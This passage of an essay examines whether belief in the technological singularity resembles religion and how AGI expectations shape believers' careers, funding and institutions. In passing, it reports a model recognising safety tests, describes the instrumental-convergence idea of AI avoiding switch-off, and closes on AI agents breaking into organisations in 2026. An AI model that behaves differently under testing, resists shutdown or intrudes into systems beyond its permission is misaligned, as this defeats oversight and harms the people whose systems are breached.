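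The best reply is that engineers often control things they can't explain. The policy writer Dean Ball points out in Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* that steam engines worked for a long time before anyone knew why, and that efforts to explain them led to thermodynamics. A commenter on *Most People Don't Realize We Have No Idea How Our AIs Work* groups AI models with plant varieties and most medicines. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, and nobody could explain how it relieves pain until 1971. Doctors controlled its use by testing doses and watching what happened.

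People controlled steam engines and aspirin before they could explain them, so control doesn't always require explanation. But this worked because the failures were small enough to learn from. Boiler explosions killed thousands of people in the nineteenth century, and people wrote safety codes in response. Aspirin also can't recognize a trial, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, sometimes said during safety tests that it thought it was being tested. Developers can control today's models well enough for most purposes by trial and error. That approach would work for a superintelligence only if its early failures were visible and survivable, and nobody can learn from current models whether they would be.

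## Is belief in the singularity a form of religion?

To many critics, people who expect a machine to save or destroy humanity, but can't yet prove that it will, resemble a sect waiting for the Last Judgement. The standard joke is that the singularity is "the rapture of the nerds". Many American evangelicals believe that in the Rapture, Christ will lift living believers straight to heaven. The novelist Ken MacLeod made a version of the joke in *The Cassini Division* (1998), and in 2012 Cory Doctorow and Charles Stross used it as the title of a comic novel.

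Popular Science's *The End Is A.I.* accuses believers in the singularity of relying on faith, in the sense of belief without enough evidence. It argues that they don't properly explain how fast computers would become thinking machines. Scholars of religion use broader definitions, and whether belief in the singularity counts as a religion depends largely on which definition a reader accepts.

### What counts as a religion?

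The historian David Noble made the most sweeping case in *The Religion of Technology* (1997), which traced Western enthusiasm for machines to the old beliefs that the end of the world was near and that new knowledge could restore what Adam lost in Eden. He meant his title "literally and historically", according to a passage quoted in *Algorithms Who Art in Apps, Hallowed Be Thy Code*. He also found religious longing in thinkers who shaped AI, from the logician George Boole to Hans Moravec, who saw disembodied intelligence as a step towards immortality.

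Noble treats religion as a quest for transcendence and salvation. Kurzweil's singularity easily fits that description, but so do many other things. In Trust's *Visionaries fulfilling the divine plan* remarks that people now call almost anything a religion, even vegetarianism. Metanexus' *Review of David F. Nobles’ “The Religion of Technology”* raises a better objection, that people may have wanted technology anyway and used religion to justify it, because inventors in a Christian society risked being accused of worldliness or magic. That is plausible for a medieval monk, but Moravec and Kurzweil did not have to justify their work to religious authorities.

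The religious-studies scholar Robert Geraci focused more narrowly on popular books on AI. In *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2008) found three features of early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic thought in them: alienation in this world, longing for a heavenly new one, and the hope of a purified body to live in it. In these books, human brains are slow, forgetful and mortal, a better world awaits in cyberspace, and people will enter it by copying their minds into machines. In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2010) relies mainly on two books by Moravec and two by Kurzweil, which he compares with texts such as 4 Ezra and the Book of Revelation.

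The match is close, partly because Geraci chose the writers who promise the most. Good's 1965 paper contains nothing about uploading or heaven. To find out how far the ideas had spread, Geraci also visited the Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, where Moravec had worked. Many people there told him they had never discussed the ideas. Of the robotics enthusiasts who answered a survey he advertised on robots.net and elsewhere, 30 percent had read at least one of the books. People who like such books were probably more likely to answer, and having read one doesn't mean that a person believes its claims.

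Geraci uses the historian David Chidester's definition of religion as how people negotiate "what it means to be human" in relation to the superhuman and the subhuman. Transhumanist groups fit this definition, and Geraci says they serve a real religious purpose by giving their members meaning and a community. But the definition also covers a sceptic who insists that no machine can match a person. We can infer very little from it about whether a belief is reasonable, and Geraci doesn't claim otherwise. He thinks these ideas deserve public debate, whether or not the predictions are accurate, because they affect what governments and companies fund.

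He also argues that a society's religion shapes what it expects of machines. In Japan, where Shinto attributes spiritual power to objects as well as people, priests performed rituals when factories installed their first robots, and the apocalyptic story was less prominent. This supports his argument, but Masayoshi Son, the Japanese founder of SoftBank, is one of the most enthusiastic believers in the singularity in business.

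James Hughes, a sociologist and transhumanist, treats the resemblance to religion as a source of error that people can correct. *Millennial tendencies in responses to apocalyptic threats* (Hughes, 2008) starts from millennialism, originally the belief in a thousand-year reign of Christ. Premillennialists expect disaster first and believe only Christ's return will end it. Postmillennialists think people must build the good kingdom before he comes. The first view encourages fatalism, and the second makes it easy to underrate danger. Hughes thinks people who know about these biases can separate a grounded estimate of risk from its "psycho-cultural baggage".

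Hughes also differs from Noble on where the belief comes from. In *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-millennial Imagination, 1626–2030*, he argues that the wish to transform human life is ancient and found in many cultures. Buddhist tradition, for example, foretells an age in which people live for 80,000 years. The Enlightenment, he argues, redirected this wish from religion and magic towards science. If Hughes is right, singularity belief shares an origin with Christian millennialism rather than descending from it.

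The philosopher John Gray is harsher. In *The Immortalization Commission* (2011), he groups Kurzweil with Victorian psychical researchers, who looked for messages from the dead, and with Bolsheviks who preserved Lenin's body, some of whom hoped that science would one day revive him. Science had made death seem final, and all of them wanted to use science to escape it. Gray sees religion as myth and practice through which people find meaning, not as a failed theory of the universe, so he objects to Kurzweil looking to science for what religion provides.

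### Kurzweil's father

Kurzweil's plan for his father is the best piece of evidence for the comparison. Fredric Kurzweil, a conductor who had fled Austria in 1938, died of a heart attack in 1970, when his son was 22. Adam Becker reports in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) that Kurzweil traces his interest in the technological future to this death. Kurzweil has kept 50 boxes of his father's letters, music, bills and other papers. He expects an AI to make a program that behaves as his father did, using these papers, DNA from the grave, and memories that microscopic robots will collect from Kurzweil's own brain. He says he can make a case that the result would be "more like my father than my father would be, were he to live".

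This depends on the view that a person is a pattern of information, so that a good enough copy is as good as the original. Philosophers dispute that view, but the plan has a problem even if the view is true, because most of the pattern is gone. In 2005 Kurzweil put the memory of a human brain at about 10^13 bits. If each box holds 2,500 pages of 2,000 characters, the 50 boxes contain about 2 billion bits, or one five-thousandth of that. The DNA adds about 6 billion bits, but nearly all of them are the same in everyone, and none records anything that happened to him.

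Kurzweil himself told *Rolling Stone* that people have no backup, so "when our hardware dies, our software dies with it". By that standard, his father's software was lost when he died in 1970. Christians who hope for resurrection don't face this problem, because they believe in a God who forgets nothing. An AI that recreated his father would have to fill the gaps with guesses, and the people best able to notice a wrong guess would be the ones whose memories it had used.

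Kurzweil has already built a modest version by feeding his father's writings into a language model. Its answers included Brahms as his father's favorite composer and "Love" as the meaning of life. Becker thinks such answers look like generic ChatGPT output. Kurzweil says the program finds the best answer his father wrote. If so, the words are genuine, but the program is closer to an index of his father's writings than to a person.

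The hope of bringing back a dead father is plainly religious by Noble's definition. It is also faith in Popular Science's sense, since nobody knows how to do most of what it would require. But it is one man's hope, and an intelligence explosion could happen without fulfilling it.

### How far does the likeness go?

Belief in the singularity most resembles religion in its expectation of an imminent break. The historian Frederic Baumgartner, quoted in an essay on the Social Science Research Council's site, defines millennialism as belief in a coming fundamental transformation of society, which would cover Vinge as well as the Book of Revelation. Vinge himself noted the likeness in the afterword to his 1986 novel *Marooned in Realtime*, where he called it an ironic accident that religious excitement about the year 2000 should coincide with what he considered "objective evidence" of a singularity.

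The essay also cites a list of more than 200 dates that people have predicted for an apocalypse. The list is a good reason to distrust anyone who announces an apocalypse, but it is weaker evidence against predictions about machines, because most of the dates came from scripture and none from measuring how fast AI research is going. The list is also biased, since nobody would have survived to add a correct prediction of human extinction.

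Religious believers and believers in the singularity both expect humanity to be saved or doomed, but religions usually decide each person's fate by conduct or faith, whereas Yudkowsky's superintelligence would kill everyone, including those who had warned against it. Greg Epstein, in *Silicon Valley’s Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, nevertheless finds threats of damnation in the tech world. The best-known example, and the movement's closest equivalent to hell, is "Roko's basilisk", an argument that a user called Roko posted on the forum LessWrong in 2010. It holds that a future AI might punish people who had known such an AI was possible and had not helped to build it. Yudkowsky deleted the post, and few people on the forum ever accepted the argument.

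Immortality matters a great deal to Kurzweil and Moravec but little to many others. Jack Clark's case at the IMF, for example, does not depend on people living longer.

Believers do have founding texts, and many believers quote the same few sentences from Ulam and Good. But they also argue with these texts, as the Extropians did with Vinge's paper, which members of a church seldom do with a gospel. Yudkowsky has also disowned most of what he wrote before 2002, which prophets seldom do.

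The first difference is the mechanism. An apocalyptic sect expects God to act, and nobody can measure how close he is to acting, whereas researchers can measure parts of Good's loop, as METR has begun to do. Kurzweil's version is harder to refute, because he doesn't say how long a gap between one technology and the next would prove him wrong. He also writes as if the outcome were certain, which is close to a belief in providence. Becker replies that Moore's law was never a law of nature. It lasted because chip industry executives decided to keep to it and paid for the work.

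Believers also disagree about whether the outcome is good. Geraci describes writers who think the transition to a machine world is morally right as well as inevitable, while Yudkowsky wants governments to stop it. This disagreement seems to weaken the comparison with religion, since Christians who expect the Second Coming are unlikely to campaign to prevent it.

### When the date passes

People who compare the singularity to a religion often cite *When Prophecy Fails*, a 1956 book by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter about Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, and her followers. Martin believed that beings from space had told her that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her group. The psychologists covertly joined the group to see what would happen when the saucers failed to come.

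In their account, the group had avoided publicity before the date. When nothing happened, Martin reported a new message that God had called off the flood because her followers had spread so much light. The group then began calling newspapers. The researchers concluded that people who have given up a great deal for a belief may hold it more strongly after it fails, and may recruit others to reassure themselves. Festinger called the discomfort that drives this "cognitive dissonance".

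Thomas Kelly, an independent scholar, read Festinger's newly unsealed papers and reached a different conclusion. Kelly (2025), in *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, shows that the group had been recruiting for months. One follower had sent two press releases, magazines had printed the prophecy, and Martin believed the space beings had ordered her to spread the word.

The researchers had also interfered. The group took Riecken for a spiritual authority and called him Brother Henry. On the night itself, he mocked Martin's first explanation and walked out. When he came back and said all his doubts had gone, she brightened and wrote the message about the light. An observer called Liz invented a dream about a flood, and Martin took her arrival as confirmation of the prophecy.

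The belief did not last either. The group broke up, and in 1955 Martin told a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected a saucer to pick her up physically. Her later followers filled 24 volumes with her teachings, and Kelly found no defence of the flood prophecy in them. Other researchers had already failed to repeat Festinger's result. A Pentecostal group that expected a disaster did not start recruiting when none came, and Jehovah's Witnesses recruited less after their predicted dates passed.

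In The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, the historian Aaron Gulyas argues that Kelly's test, which counts only belief in the specific prophecy, is too narrow. He says Martin and her closest followers became more committed to UFOs even though they stopped believing in the predicted flood. Both men can be right, since a person can give up a date and keep the world view that produced it. Gulyas also doubts that the flaws in one study do much to weaken the idea of cognitive dissonance.

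Scholars also disagree about how often religious groups in general survive a failed prophecy. Dawson (1999) reviewed the studies and concluded that many do. Kelly (2023) disputes this in *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal*, and he has pointed out that groups that survive are much easier to find and study than those that vanish. Some groups do survive, such as a Baha'i sect studied by the sociologist Robert Balch and his colleagues, whose leader set twenty dates for Armageddon or lesser disasters between 1980 and 1995.

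Among singularity believers, Yudkowsky had relied on Festinger's book in an essay about how groups become more extreme when their doubters leave, as a reader notes in LessWrong's discussion *Debunking When Prophecy Fails*. The reader adds that Festinger's team may be a better example of their theory than Martin was, because they made a bold prediction, saw it fail and then campaigned to spread the theory.

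Singularity writers have missed many of their predicted dates, but none of them gathered followers to wait for one. Good changed his forecast to a later date, and Yudkowsky dropped his date along with his plan for reaching it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published a scenario called *AI 2027* with several colleagues in April 2025, but by that November his own estimate was around 2030. Clark changed his forecast to an earlier date in 2026.

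Revising a date is not enough to show that a belief is scientific, because the leader who predicted Armageddon twenty times also revised his dates. But he did so after each prediction failed, while Kokotajlo and Clark changed their estimates before the dates arrived, in opposite directions, because of how fast AI was improving.

Kurzweil behaves more as Festinger would have predicted. In 2010 he graded 147 of his forecasts for 2009 and gave himself 86 percent, counting as correct a dozen that he thought would come true within a couple of years. Becker says some outside estimates were much lower. In 2009 Kurzweil said that by 2024 technology would be able to return him to a biological age of forty. In 2024 he told an audience that by 2029 diligent people would gain back a year of life for every year they lived. He blamed safety concerns for the slow progress of brain implants and suggested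 testing them on simulated brains instead. Becker points out that such simulations require brain scanners that Kurzweil also expected but that haven't arrived. Kurzweil has kept his dates of 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the singularity, and the AI forecast, at least, looks better now than when he made it.

### Does the resemblance count against the belief?

Believers reply that none of this shows they are wrong. Philosophers call it the genetic fallacy to reject a claim because of where it came from. Georges Lemaître, who proposed in 1931 that the universe began as a single "primeval atom", was a Catholic priest. The astronomer Fred Hoyle disliked the theory partly because it resembled Genesis, but the evidence has supported Lemaître. In the same way, Kurzweil's grief does not show that his forecasts about the price of computing are wrong.

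The critics have a good answer. Becker says that Kurzweil isn't crazy or stupid, but that his extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, and people should be especially careful with a claim that promises them what they most want. Probability theory shows where this matters. Let H be the claim and B the fact that many intelligent people believe it. Then

odds of H after learning B = odds of H before × P(B if H is true) / P(B if H is false)

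Suppose a listener starts by giving the claim a 10 percent chance of being true, which is odds of 1 to 9. If intelligent people would believe it with a probability of 0.8 if it were true and 0.2 if it were false, learning that they believe it multiplies the listener's odds by four and raises the chance to about 31 percent. But if the claim is so attractive that they would believe it with a probability of 0.6 even if it were false, the odds rise by only a third, and the chance rises to about 13 percent.

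The idea's attraction therefore makes believers' confidence weaker evidence, along with anything that depends on their judgement, such as a list of milestones or a forecaster's marks for his own forecasts. It doesn't affect a transistor count or a computer-checked proof. In about 2014 the novelist and technologist Ramez Naam told Popular Science that AI was not moving towards generality in any way, and that engineers were only building better specialised systems. That was a fair description of the evidence then, but it is no longer true. A belief that rested on vague arguments in 2014 can have real support in 2026, even if the people who hold it haven't changed.

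Wishful thinking also explains some believers much better than others. It doesn't fit Hofstadter, who was horrified by his own conclusion, or Yudkowsky, whose change of mind meant giving up the future he had looked forward to. Dread can be attractive too, since it lets people see their own lifetime as the most important in history, but its appeal is less obvious than that of eternal life.

Sceptics can also engage in wishful thinking. In his 1950 paper, Turing described people who hope machines can't think because the consequences would be too dreadful. He suspected that this feeling was strongest among intellectuals, who value thinking most and base their belief in human superiority on it. He didn't consider the argument worth refuting, and wrote that such people needed consolation, which they might look for in the transmigration of souls.

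## How do singularity expectations change the people who hold them?

People's hopes and fears affect whether they believe in a singularity. The belief also affects how they live, because someone who expects AI to transform the world within a few years has reasons to change jobs, leave university or start a company now. If enough people act this way, they may bring the singularity closer.

### How a promise becomes a target

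Sociologists of expectations study how predictions about a technology attract money, people and rules, and so help to shape it. Van Lente (1993), in *Promising technology*, argued that promises turn into requirements. The process goes roughly like this:

1. Somebody promises that a technology will do something valuable.
2. The promise draws the attention of investors, officials and young researchers who are choosing a subject.
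3. Attention brings money and recruits.
4. Money and recruits create obligations. Researchers have to report progress towards what they promised, and companies that have hired staff need the technology to arrive.
5. The promise becomes a target. Even people who doubt it work towards it, because a competitor might get there first.

Any progress makes the next promise more believable, and the cycle starts again.

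Van Lente and his colleague Arie Rip used Moore's law as an example. In 1965 Gordon Moore noticed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling every year. He predicted that this would continue for ten years, and in 1975 he revised the forecast to a doubling every two years. Companies began to plan by the forecast, which helped to make it come true. An engineer who started designing a chip in 1990 for sale in 1993 had to assume that rival chips would by then have almost three times as many components. From the early 1990s the American chip industry published roadmaps of what each stage of manufacturing had to achieve and by when. Later editions marked in red the requirements that nobody yet knew how to meet, so suppliers of lenses and chemicals could see what they had to invent.

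Agreement alone was not enough. The industry also expected processor clock speeds to keep rising, and Intel hoped to reach 10 gigahertz, but speeds stalled at about 4 gigahertz in the mid-2000s because the chips got too hot. Van Lente's own example was the worldwide race for high-definition television, in which Japan and Europe spent heavily on analogue systems that digital television soon made obsolete. A shared expectation can speed up something physically possible, but it can also commit thousands of people to the wrong design. The theory describes both cases equally well, so it can't show whether a particular promise is true.

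### Where the money went

The promise of AGI has attracted both attention and money. The scenario *AI 2027* drew almost a million visitors within weeks, according to the AI Futures Project's follow-up post, *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism*. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the scenario's authors gave talks at Harvard and OpenAI and that Vice President JD Vance read it. On 19 November 2026 Anthropic completed the largest initial public offering on record, raising $81 billion, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

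Zvi's *Being Against Handoverism* quotes a post by an OpenAI employee known as roon, who writes that being "agi pilled", or convinced that AGI is coming, has been the best predictor of an organisation's success for decades. He says that organisations converge on bringing AGI about faster, whatever they originally wanted. But he is generalising from the organisations that succeeded. Thinking Machines, for example, the supercomputer maker that hosted the 1992 workshop on brains and hardware, was as convinced as anyone, and it went bankrupt two years later.

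Fear of AGI has raised much less money than hope for it. EA Crux Project's *Field Building Analysis*, which compiles other people's estimates, puts philanthropic funding for AI safety at $110 million to $130 million in 2024. It counts about 1,100 full-time AI safety workers in 2025, after growth of 21 to 30 percent a year since 2020. Anthropic's share sale alone raised nearly 700 times as much as a year of this philanthropic funding. That comparison leaves out AI companies' own spending on safety and sets one exceptional sale against annual funding. Even so, most of the money attracted by the expectation of AGI goes to building it.

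### What observers have seen

The anthropologist Abou Farman spent several years among American immortalists, people who hope technology will let them escape death, and described them in *On Not Dying* (2020). Some had arranged for a company to freeze their bodies. They usually paid through life insurance and wore a bracelet with instructions for doctors. Farman connects their hopes to secular culture, which gave up belief in the soul without providing another accepted answer to death. Such fieldwork shows how a belief becomes part of daily life. But most of Farman's subjects had committed themselves before he met them, and only a few thousand people worldwide have signed up to be frozen.

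The main study of the AI safety field is *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024). It examines four places where the community produces both knowledge and new members: web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. In the typical path it describes, a student joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, takes career advice from the community and gets a job at a company that builds language models. The same community then supplies the papers the new employee reads and the forecasts that make the work seem urgent. Many of its members belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible. In 2022 its finances depended heavily on the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, whose fund closed when his exchange collapsed that year.

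In the podcast *AI Safety's Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed calls the result a spiral of reproduced urgency and says American fear of China sustains much of it. The four-part map is useful, but it doesn't compare this community with any other. Climate scientists and cancer researchers also recruit students, offer prizes and read one another's papers, so these practices alone can't show that the community's conclusions are wrong.

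Insiders make some of the same complaints. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) interviewed 17 specialists, and the mistakes they saw in their own field included insularity, too much reliance on theoretical arguments, a lack of independent thought, and helping to start a race between companies. All of them already accepted to some degree that AI might threaten human existence, so the sample leaves out anyone who had considered the idea and rejected it. Drexler, whose 1986 book popularized nanotechnology and who influenced many early singularitarians, says the field has mistaken possibilities for inevitabilities.

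### Careers, studies and savings

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that those least worried about catastrophe also knew least about the standard arguments for it. Only 21 percent of the experts had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that machines with very different goals would all find it useful to gain resources and avoid being switched off. The survey can't show whether learning the arguments makes people worried or worried people look for the arguments. Some experts read the arguments and rejected them. One complained that the reading supplied with the survey reminded them of Kurzweil, who they thought had assumed that having as many transistors as the brain has neurons would be enough for human-level intelligence.

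Evidence about larger decisions is mostly journalism. In August 2025 *Forbes* reported that Alice Blair had left MIT because she feared that AGI might kill her before she could graduate, and had gone to work for an AI safety organisation. Adam Kaufman had left Harvard for another such group. The same expectation had led his brother, girlfriend and roommate to take leave and work at OpenAI, which may be creating the danger that his group studies.

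Attitudes to saving are similarly split. Nate Soares told *The Atlantic* in 2025 that he doesn't put money aside for retirement because he doesn't expect the world to be around. Others in San Francisco are hurrying to get rich because they fear that AI will soon make labour worthless and leave anyone without capital in a "permanent underclass". The writer Jasmine Sun discusses this phrase with 80,000 Hours, a career advice charity. Sun goes to the AI world's parties and interviews people from its rival factions, which gives her excellent access but skews her sample towards people who go to such parties.

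Some believers change very little. In 2024 Julia Wise, a longtime effective altruist, published an essay on raising her children "on the eve of AI". She wrote that she didn't know whether the world was about to get much better or much worse, and she went on giving them an ordinary childhood. Reporters have little reason to write about parents like her, so the published cases probably exaggerate how much people change their plans.

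### Living with a short timeline

Believers often state their expectations as probabilities. "P(doom)", the chance that AI causes a catastrophe, has become a common question at their gatherings. Newellstreet's *On AI Doom* lists some famous answers: 20 percent from Elon Musk, 25 percent from Dario Amodei and 50 percent from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Musk's and Amodei's numbers aren't directly comparable, because his refers to human extinction and Amodei's to a "really, really bad outcome". Nobody can check the estimates, since a single future can't show whether 20 or 50 percent was better. But giving a number does make it obvious when someone has changed their mind.

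Short timelines also make people impatient, sometimes irrationally. *Enough about AI timelines*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, complains that people abandon promising projects that would peak in 2029 and spend months looking for faster and worse ones. They treat the median of their forecast as a deadline after which nothing counts, though it is only the date by which they think there is an even chance that AGI will have arrived.

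Suppose someone's median forecast for the singularity is three years away, and the chance that there is still time to be useful falls by the same proportion every year. The table compares how much good two projects would do in each year.

| Year | Chance that there is still time | Slow project | Fast project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 63% | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 50% | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 40% | 6 | 3 |
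| 5 | 31% | 6 | 3 |

A short timeline can justify choosing a faster project, but less often than people think. The fast project scores 8 to the slow project's 7 for someone who counts only the first three years, but 7.1 to 8.3 for someone who multiplies each year's result by its probability.

Secrecy follows more directly from the belief. In 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute decided to keep its new results private by default, partly because it feared that good ideas about controlling AI might also help people build it. The decision was reasonable given what the Institute believed, but it left outsiders unable to judge the research. Anthropic gave a similar but more commercial reason for withholding the evidence behind METR's estimate of its speed-up.

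Many believers also defer to a handful of forecasters. If a hundred people adopt Daniel Kokotajlo's date, they add nothing to the evidence for it, though a newcomer who hears it from all of them may think they do. Kokotajlo and his colleagues publish their reasoning. In 2026 the AI Futures Project reported that he had changed his view of what an AI needs before it can replace programmers. He had thought it should be able to complete tasks that take a person three years, with an 80 percent success rate. After trying Claude Opus 4.6, he lowered the three years to one. Anyone who adopts his date is also relying on this personal judgement about one model.

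Strangely, some believers work for the companies they fear. After the White House's AI adviser accused Anthropic of scaremongering in October 2025, Albergotti (2025) wrote in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* that he thought Anthropic's Clark and Amodei meant what they said. He also quoted the commentator Liron Shapira, who agreed that the company's staff are sincere but considered its position hypocritical, because building AI itself makes it acceptable for anybody else to do so.

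Amodei's defence is a "race to the top", in which one company adopts a responsible practice and competition for staff makes the others follow. In an extract in Zvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei says that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice attracted them to Anthropic, and that rivals become much more interested in the practice after a few such conversations. This probably works for practices that are easy to copy. But Zvi points out that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence, which gives its rivals a reason to hurry. The people who join may together speed up the race, even if each is right that a more careless applicant would otherwise get the job.

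### Cegłowski and the funny robes

Maciej Cegłowski, a programmer, attacked these effects in *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk published on his website Idle Words. He offers an "inside" argument, about whether superintelligence is likely, and an "outside" argument, about the people who believe in it. He illustrates the outside argument with visitors in funny robes who come to the door and make an unanswerable case that a UFO will arrive in two years. A sensible person, he says, would also give weight to everything else about them, which suggests a cult.

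Cegłowski then argues that sincere belief makes people grandiose, because trillions of future lives seem to be at stake and no other problem seems as important. He thinks it also encourages a few clever people to believe they must take charge of the world before a machine does. He describes "AI cosplay", in which believers in Silicon Valley seem to be working through Bostrom's list of six skills that an AI would need to take over the world: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and making money. His main example is Sam Altman, who at the time ran the start-up investor Y Combinator and had teams working on how to reinvent cities.

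Cegłowski's description of Altman still looks accurate, but it is weak evidence that Altman's beliefs about superintelligence changed him. Ambitious founders manipulated people and tried to remake cities long before anyone worried about superintelligence. To support his claim, Cegłowski would need to compare believers with equally rich and ambitious people who don't share those beliefs.

Cegłowski's own opening story also counts against the outside argument. In 1945, he says, physicists wondered whether the first atomic bomb might set fire to the atmosphere. They settled the question by calculation, which nobody could have done by observing how the physicists behaved. Cegłowski answers that in 2016 AI risk was "completely inaccessible to experiment", so no comparable calculation existed. That was largely true then, but researchers can now measure how much AI speeds up AI research and test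 how models behave when they have a chance to cheat. The outside argument is most useful when nobody can examine the inside one, and it should count for less as evidence accumulates.

The philosopher Huw Price has a different reply to people who want to dismiss the subject. *Big bang, low bar*, which he wrote after the journal *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday", argues that the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. Most people would ignore a 1 percent chance of rain but not a 1 percent chance that their plane will crash. This is a good reason to investigate an odd-sounding danger, but it doesn't establish how much to spend on it. Cegłowski is right that somebody can justify almost anything by multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous number of lives.

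### The TESCREAL dispute

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres blame the push to build AGI on a family of beliefs they call TESCREAL, after transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism (which hopes to spread intelligence through the universe), rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Rationalism here means the community that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing, and longtermism is the view that effects on the far future matter enormously in ethics. In their 2024 paper, presented in DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they trace the values behind the pursuit of AGI to the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. They argue that the movement's prejudices persist among people who build AGI, and that talk of safety and benefiting humanity helps those people avoid responsibility for present harms. They want researchers to build systems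 for well-defined tasks, because engineers can test such systems properly.

Some of the historical link between transhumanism and eugenics is well documented. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, became president of the British Eugenics Society two years later. But a belief's origins don't show what people who hold it today think. Finding out would require comparing the attitudes of AGI researchers with those of other engineers.

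In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, Ozy Brennan objects to treating the seven beliefs as one ideology. Brennan compares Yudkowsky, who wants to stop AI research, with the investor Marc Andreessen, who thinks that delaying AI will lead to deaths. Both assume that AI will largely determine the future, much as Republicans and Democrats both assume that citizens should choose their leaders by voting. Brennan says a medieval peasant would find such shared assumptions striking, and that the word TESCREAL can likewise help outsiders notice what these groups have in common. But according to Brennan, Torres treats anyone who holds one of the beliefs as holding them all, although many effective altruists who worry about AI are not transhumanists.

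Brennan also thinks the dispute is more about facts than philosophy. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone within 30 years will worry about AI more than about climate change, whether or not they care about people who will live a million years from now. This is a good reply to the claim that longtermism drives the whole field. But it answers less of the 2024 paper than it seems to, because Brennan concentrates on Torres's other writing and says little about eugenics or whom current AI harms.

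*Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) makes a narrower criticism that is harder to answer. It argues that a "techno-utopian approach" dominates the study of existential risk and defines a catastrophe as the loss of vast future value, even if nobody dies. Most people don't hold the values behind this definition, yet researchers who use it speak for humanity. The criticism holds even if those researchers disagree with one another about everything else.

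### Skynet and the mole-rat

*On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats* (Agar and Vilaça, 2025) is less hostile. Agar and Vilaça accept that superintelligence is possible and perhaps imminent, but they worry that it makes too good a story. The sociologist Max Weber used "charisma" for a quality that makes people treat a leader as if he had superhuman powers, and Agar and Vilaça extend the term to threats. Conservationists face a similar problem with animals, because the public cares a great deal about the Siberian tiger and very little about the sandy blind mole-rat. By the same measure, Skynet, the murderous computer of the *Terminator* films, is a far more charismatic threat than climate change.

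Agar and Vilaça argue that charisma does harm because people have what the psychologist Elke Weber calls a "finite pool of worry", so anyone who worries more about Skynet must worry less about something else. They therefore distinguish intrinsic reasons for worrying more, which are new evidence about a danger, from extrinsic ones, such as a popular film. They admit that ChatGPT was an intrinsic reason to worry somewhat more about superintelligence, but they suspect that films account for part of the increase in worry.

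Psychologists have found only mixed support for the finite pool of worry. In *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions*, Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) surveyed 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020, after the pandemic had begun, and found little sign that concern about the climate had fallen. But the review *Climate Anxiety in Perspective* cites studies in which online discussion of the climate and attention to climate news did fall during the pandemic, so people may stay worried about something while talking about it less.

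*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports a more direct test. In three experiments, 10,800 people saw headlines about AI as a catastrophic danger, about its present harms or about its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. Every group was more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe. This is strong evidence against a simple trade-off between the two worries in people's minds. It is weaker evidence about legislatures and charities, as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out. A committee has limited time, so discussing superintelligence leaves less of it for biased hiring software, even if the members worry about both.

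Even there, a trade-off is not inevitable. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) notes that ChatGPT increased investment in AI and fear of AI at the same time, so the fear needn't have caused the hype. Agar and Vilaça's main omission, which they admit, is that they don't estimate how likely a hostile superintelligence is. Without that estimate, nobody can say whether people worry about it too much. By Agar and Vilaça's own distinction, the break-ins by AI agents in 2026 are an intrinsic reason to worry more.

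### Asking for brakes

In July 2026 more than 1,100 researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an open letter asking governments to help develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories wanted governments to be able to slow development if AI began to improve AI faster than institutions could follow, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Leo Gao of OpenAI explained in the statement that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally", Shivam reports. Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reports that Amodei and several of his co-founders signed the letter and that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it.

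Here van Lente's process began with a fear, as the expectation of recursive self-improvement produced a requirement for ways to slow it down. *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, by Fist and Khan, puts the number of signatures at more than 1,300 and says the letter depends on three claims: AI companies are close to fully automating their research, doing so would be dangerous, and preparing to slow down is a good response. The first claim is a forecast, and the signatories acted on it without waiting to see whether it came true.

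They were also reacting to things that had already happened. OpenAI disclosed in the same fortnight that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Anthropic and Google each later admitted that their models had broken into three organisations. These incidents may explain the autumn calls for caution at least as well as any belief in a singularity. But they don't explain why the July letter focused on automated research, which had little to do with the break-in.

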